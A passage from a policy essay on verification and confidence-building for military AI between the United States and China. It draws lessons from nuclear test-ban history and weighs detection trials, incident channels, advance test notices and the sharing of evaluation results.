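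An earlier attempt was much quicker and less durable. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. But they had left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to inspect, and new American data soon suggested that they had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford say this data was misleading. A long series of shared trials would have made such a dispute easier to settle.

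For military AI, trials could begin with public models and ordinary chips, so that neither side exposed a weapon. One team would run declared work and sometimes hide a known amount of other work in it. The other team would try to identify the weeks with hidden work. After several hundred rounds, both governments would have measured detection and false-alarm rates to replace those assumed in the calculations above. The results would probably overstate how well the method works, because neither country would reveal its best ways of hiding work in a trial.

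Daley warns that AI can't wait twenty years, and proposes short, repeated rounds that could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Technical solutions may also become outdated faster for AI than for seismology. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observes that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", while political progress can reverse almost overnight. This fits the test ban, whose monitoring network operates although the treaty has never entered into force. It may not fit AI, because a new generation of chips may defeat a monitor designed for the last one, whereas an explosion still shakes the ground much as it did in 1976.

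### When proof falls short

Governments that can't prove their claims can still lower the risk of a misunderstanding. In September, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue and incident channel. Lonergan expects these to leave the balance of AI power unchanged, which may be why both governments could accept them. She finds common ground in their concern about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China acknowledged in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. An obvious subject for the two countries to discuss is therefore what each would tell the other if an AI system malfunctioned near its nuclear forces.

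A message through an incident channel is easy to fake, and a government that had ordered a cyber attack could blame a faulty AI system. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests a partial solution. If a state has already disclosed a weakness in its system, its later claim that the weakness caused an accident is more believable. But a rival also learns from the disclosure what to attack, so disclosure suits faults that an enemy can't easily trigger.

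Advance notices of tests are easier to check, because a rival can see whether a drone swarm appears over the announced range on the announced day. Notices can also make monitoring more reliable. If they cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5 percent to 1 percent, 83 percent of alarms would be correct instead of 49 percent. A cheat might still announce a forbidden test as a permitted one.

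The two countries could also exchange information on how they test military AI. Shoker and colleagues propose sharing results from standard evaluations and from red teams, whose members try to make a model misbehave. Such results can show what a model does without revealing how its developers built it. But they give only a partial view, and a state can choose which results to share. Describing a test method would be safer than sharing results. For instance, each side could explain how it checks that officers notice a computer's mistakes.

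The evidence that such measures work is mixed. Shoker and colleagues report that Russia kept sending notices of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine, under an arrangement dating from the Cold War. The unverified pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). A study by the think tank CNAS (2024) of rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft found verifiable measures promising but noted that successful ones have been rare. It is also hard to tell how well such measures work, because nobody can count the crises that a hotline prevented.

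Talks between the United States and China have sometimes failed because the two sides came for different reasons. At their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The two sides can also misread each other's signals. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team took steps it thought showed restraint, and the Chinese team saw them as preparations for combat.

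Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Notices of large drone tests would meet those conditions better than a general discussion of AI risk. Each side could begin by announcing tests that the other would detect by satellite anyway.
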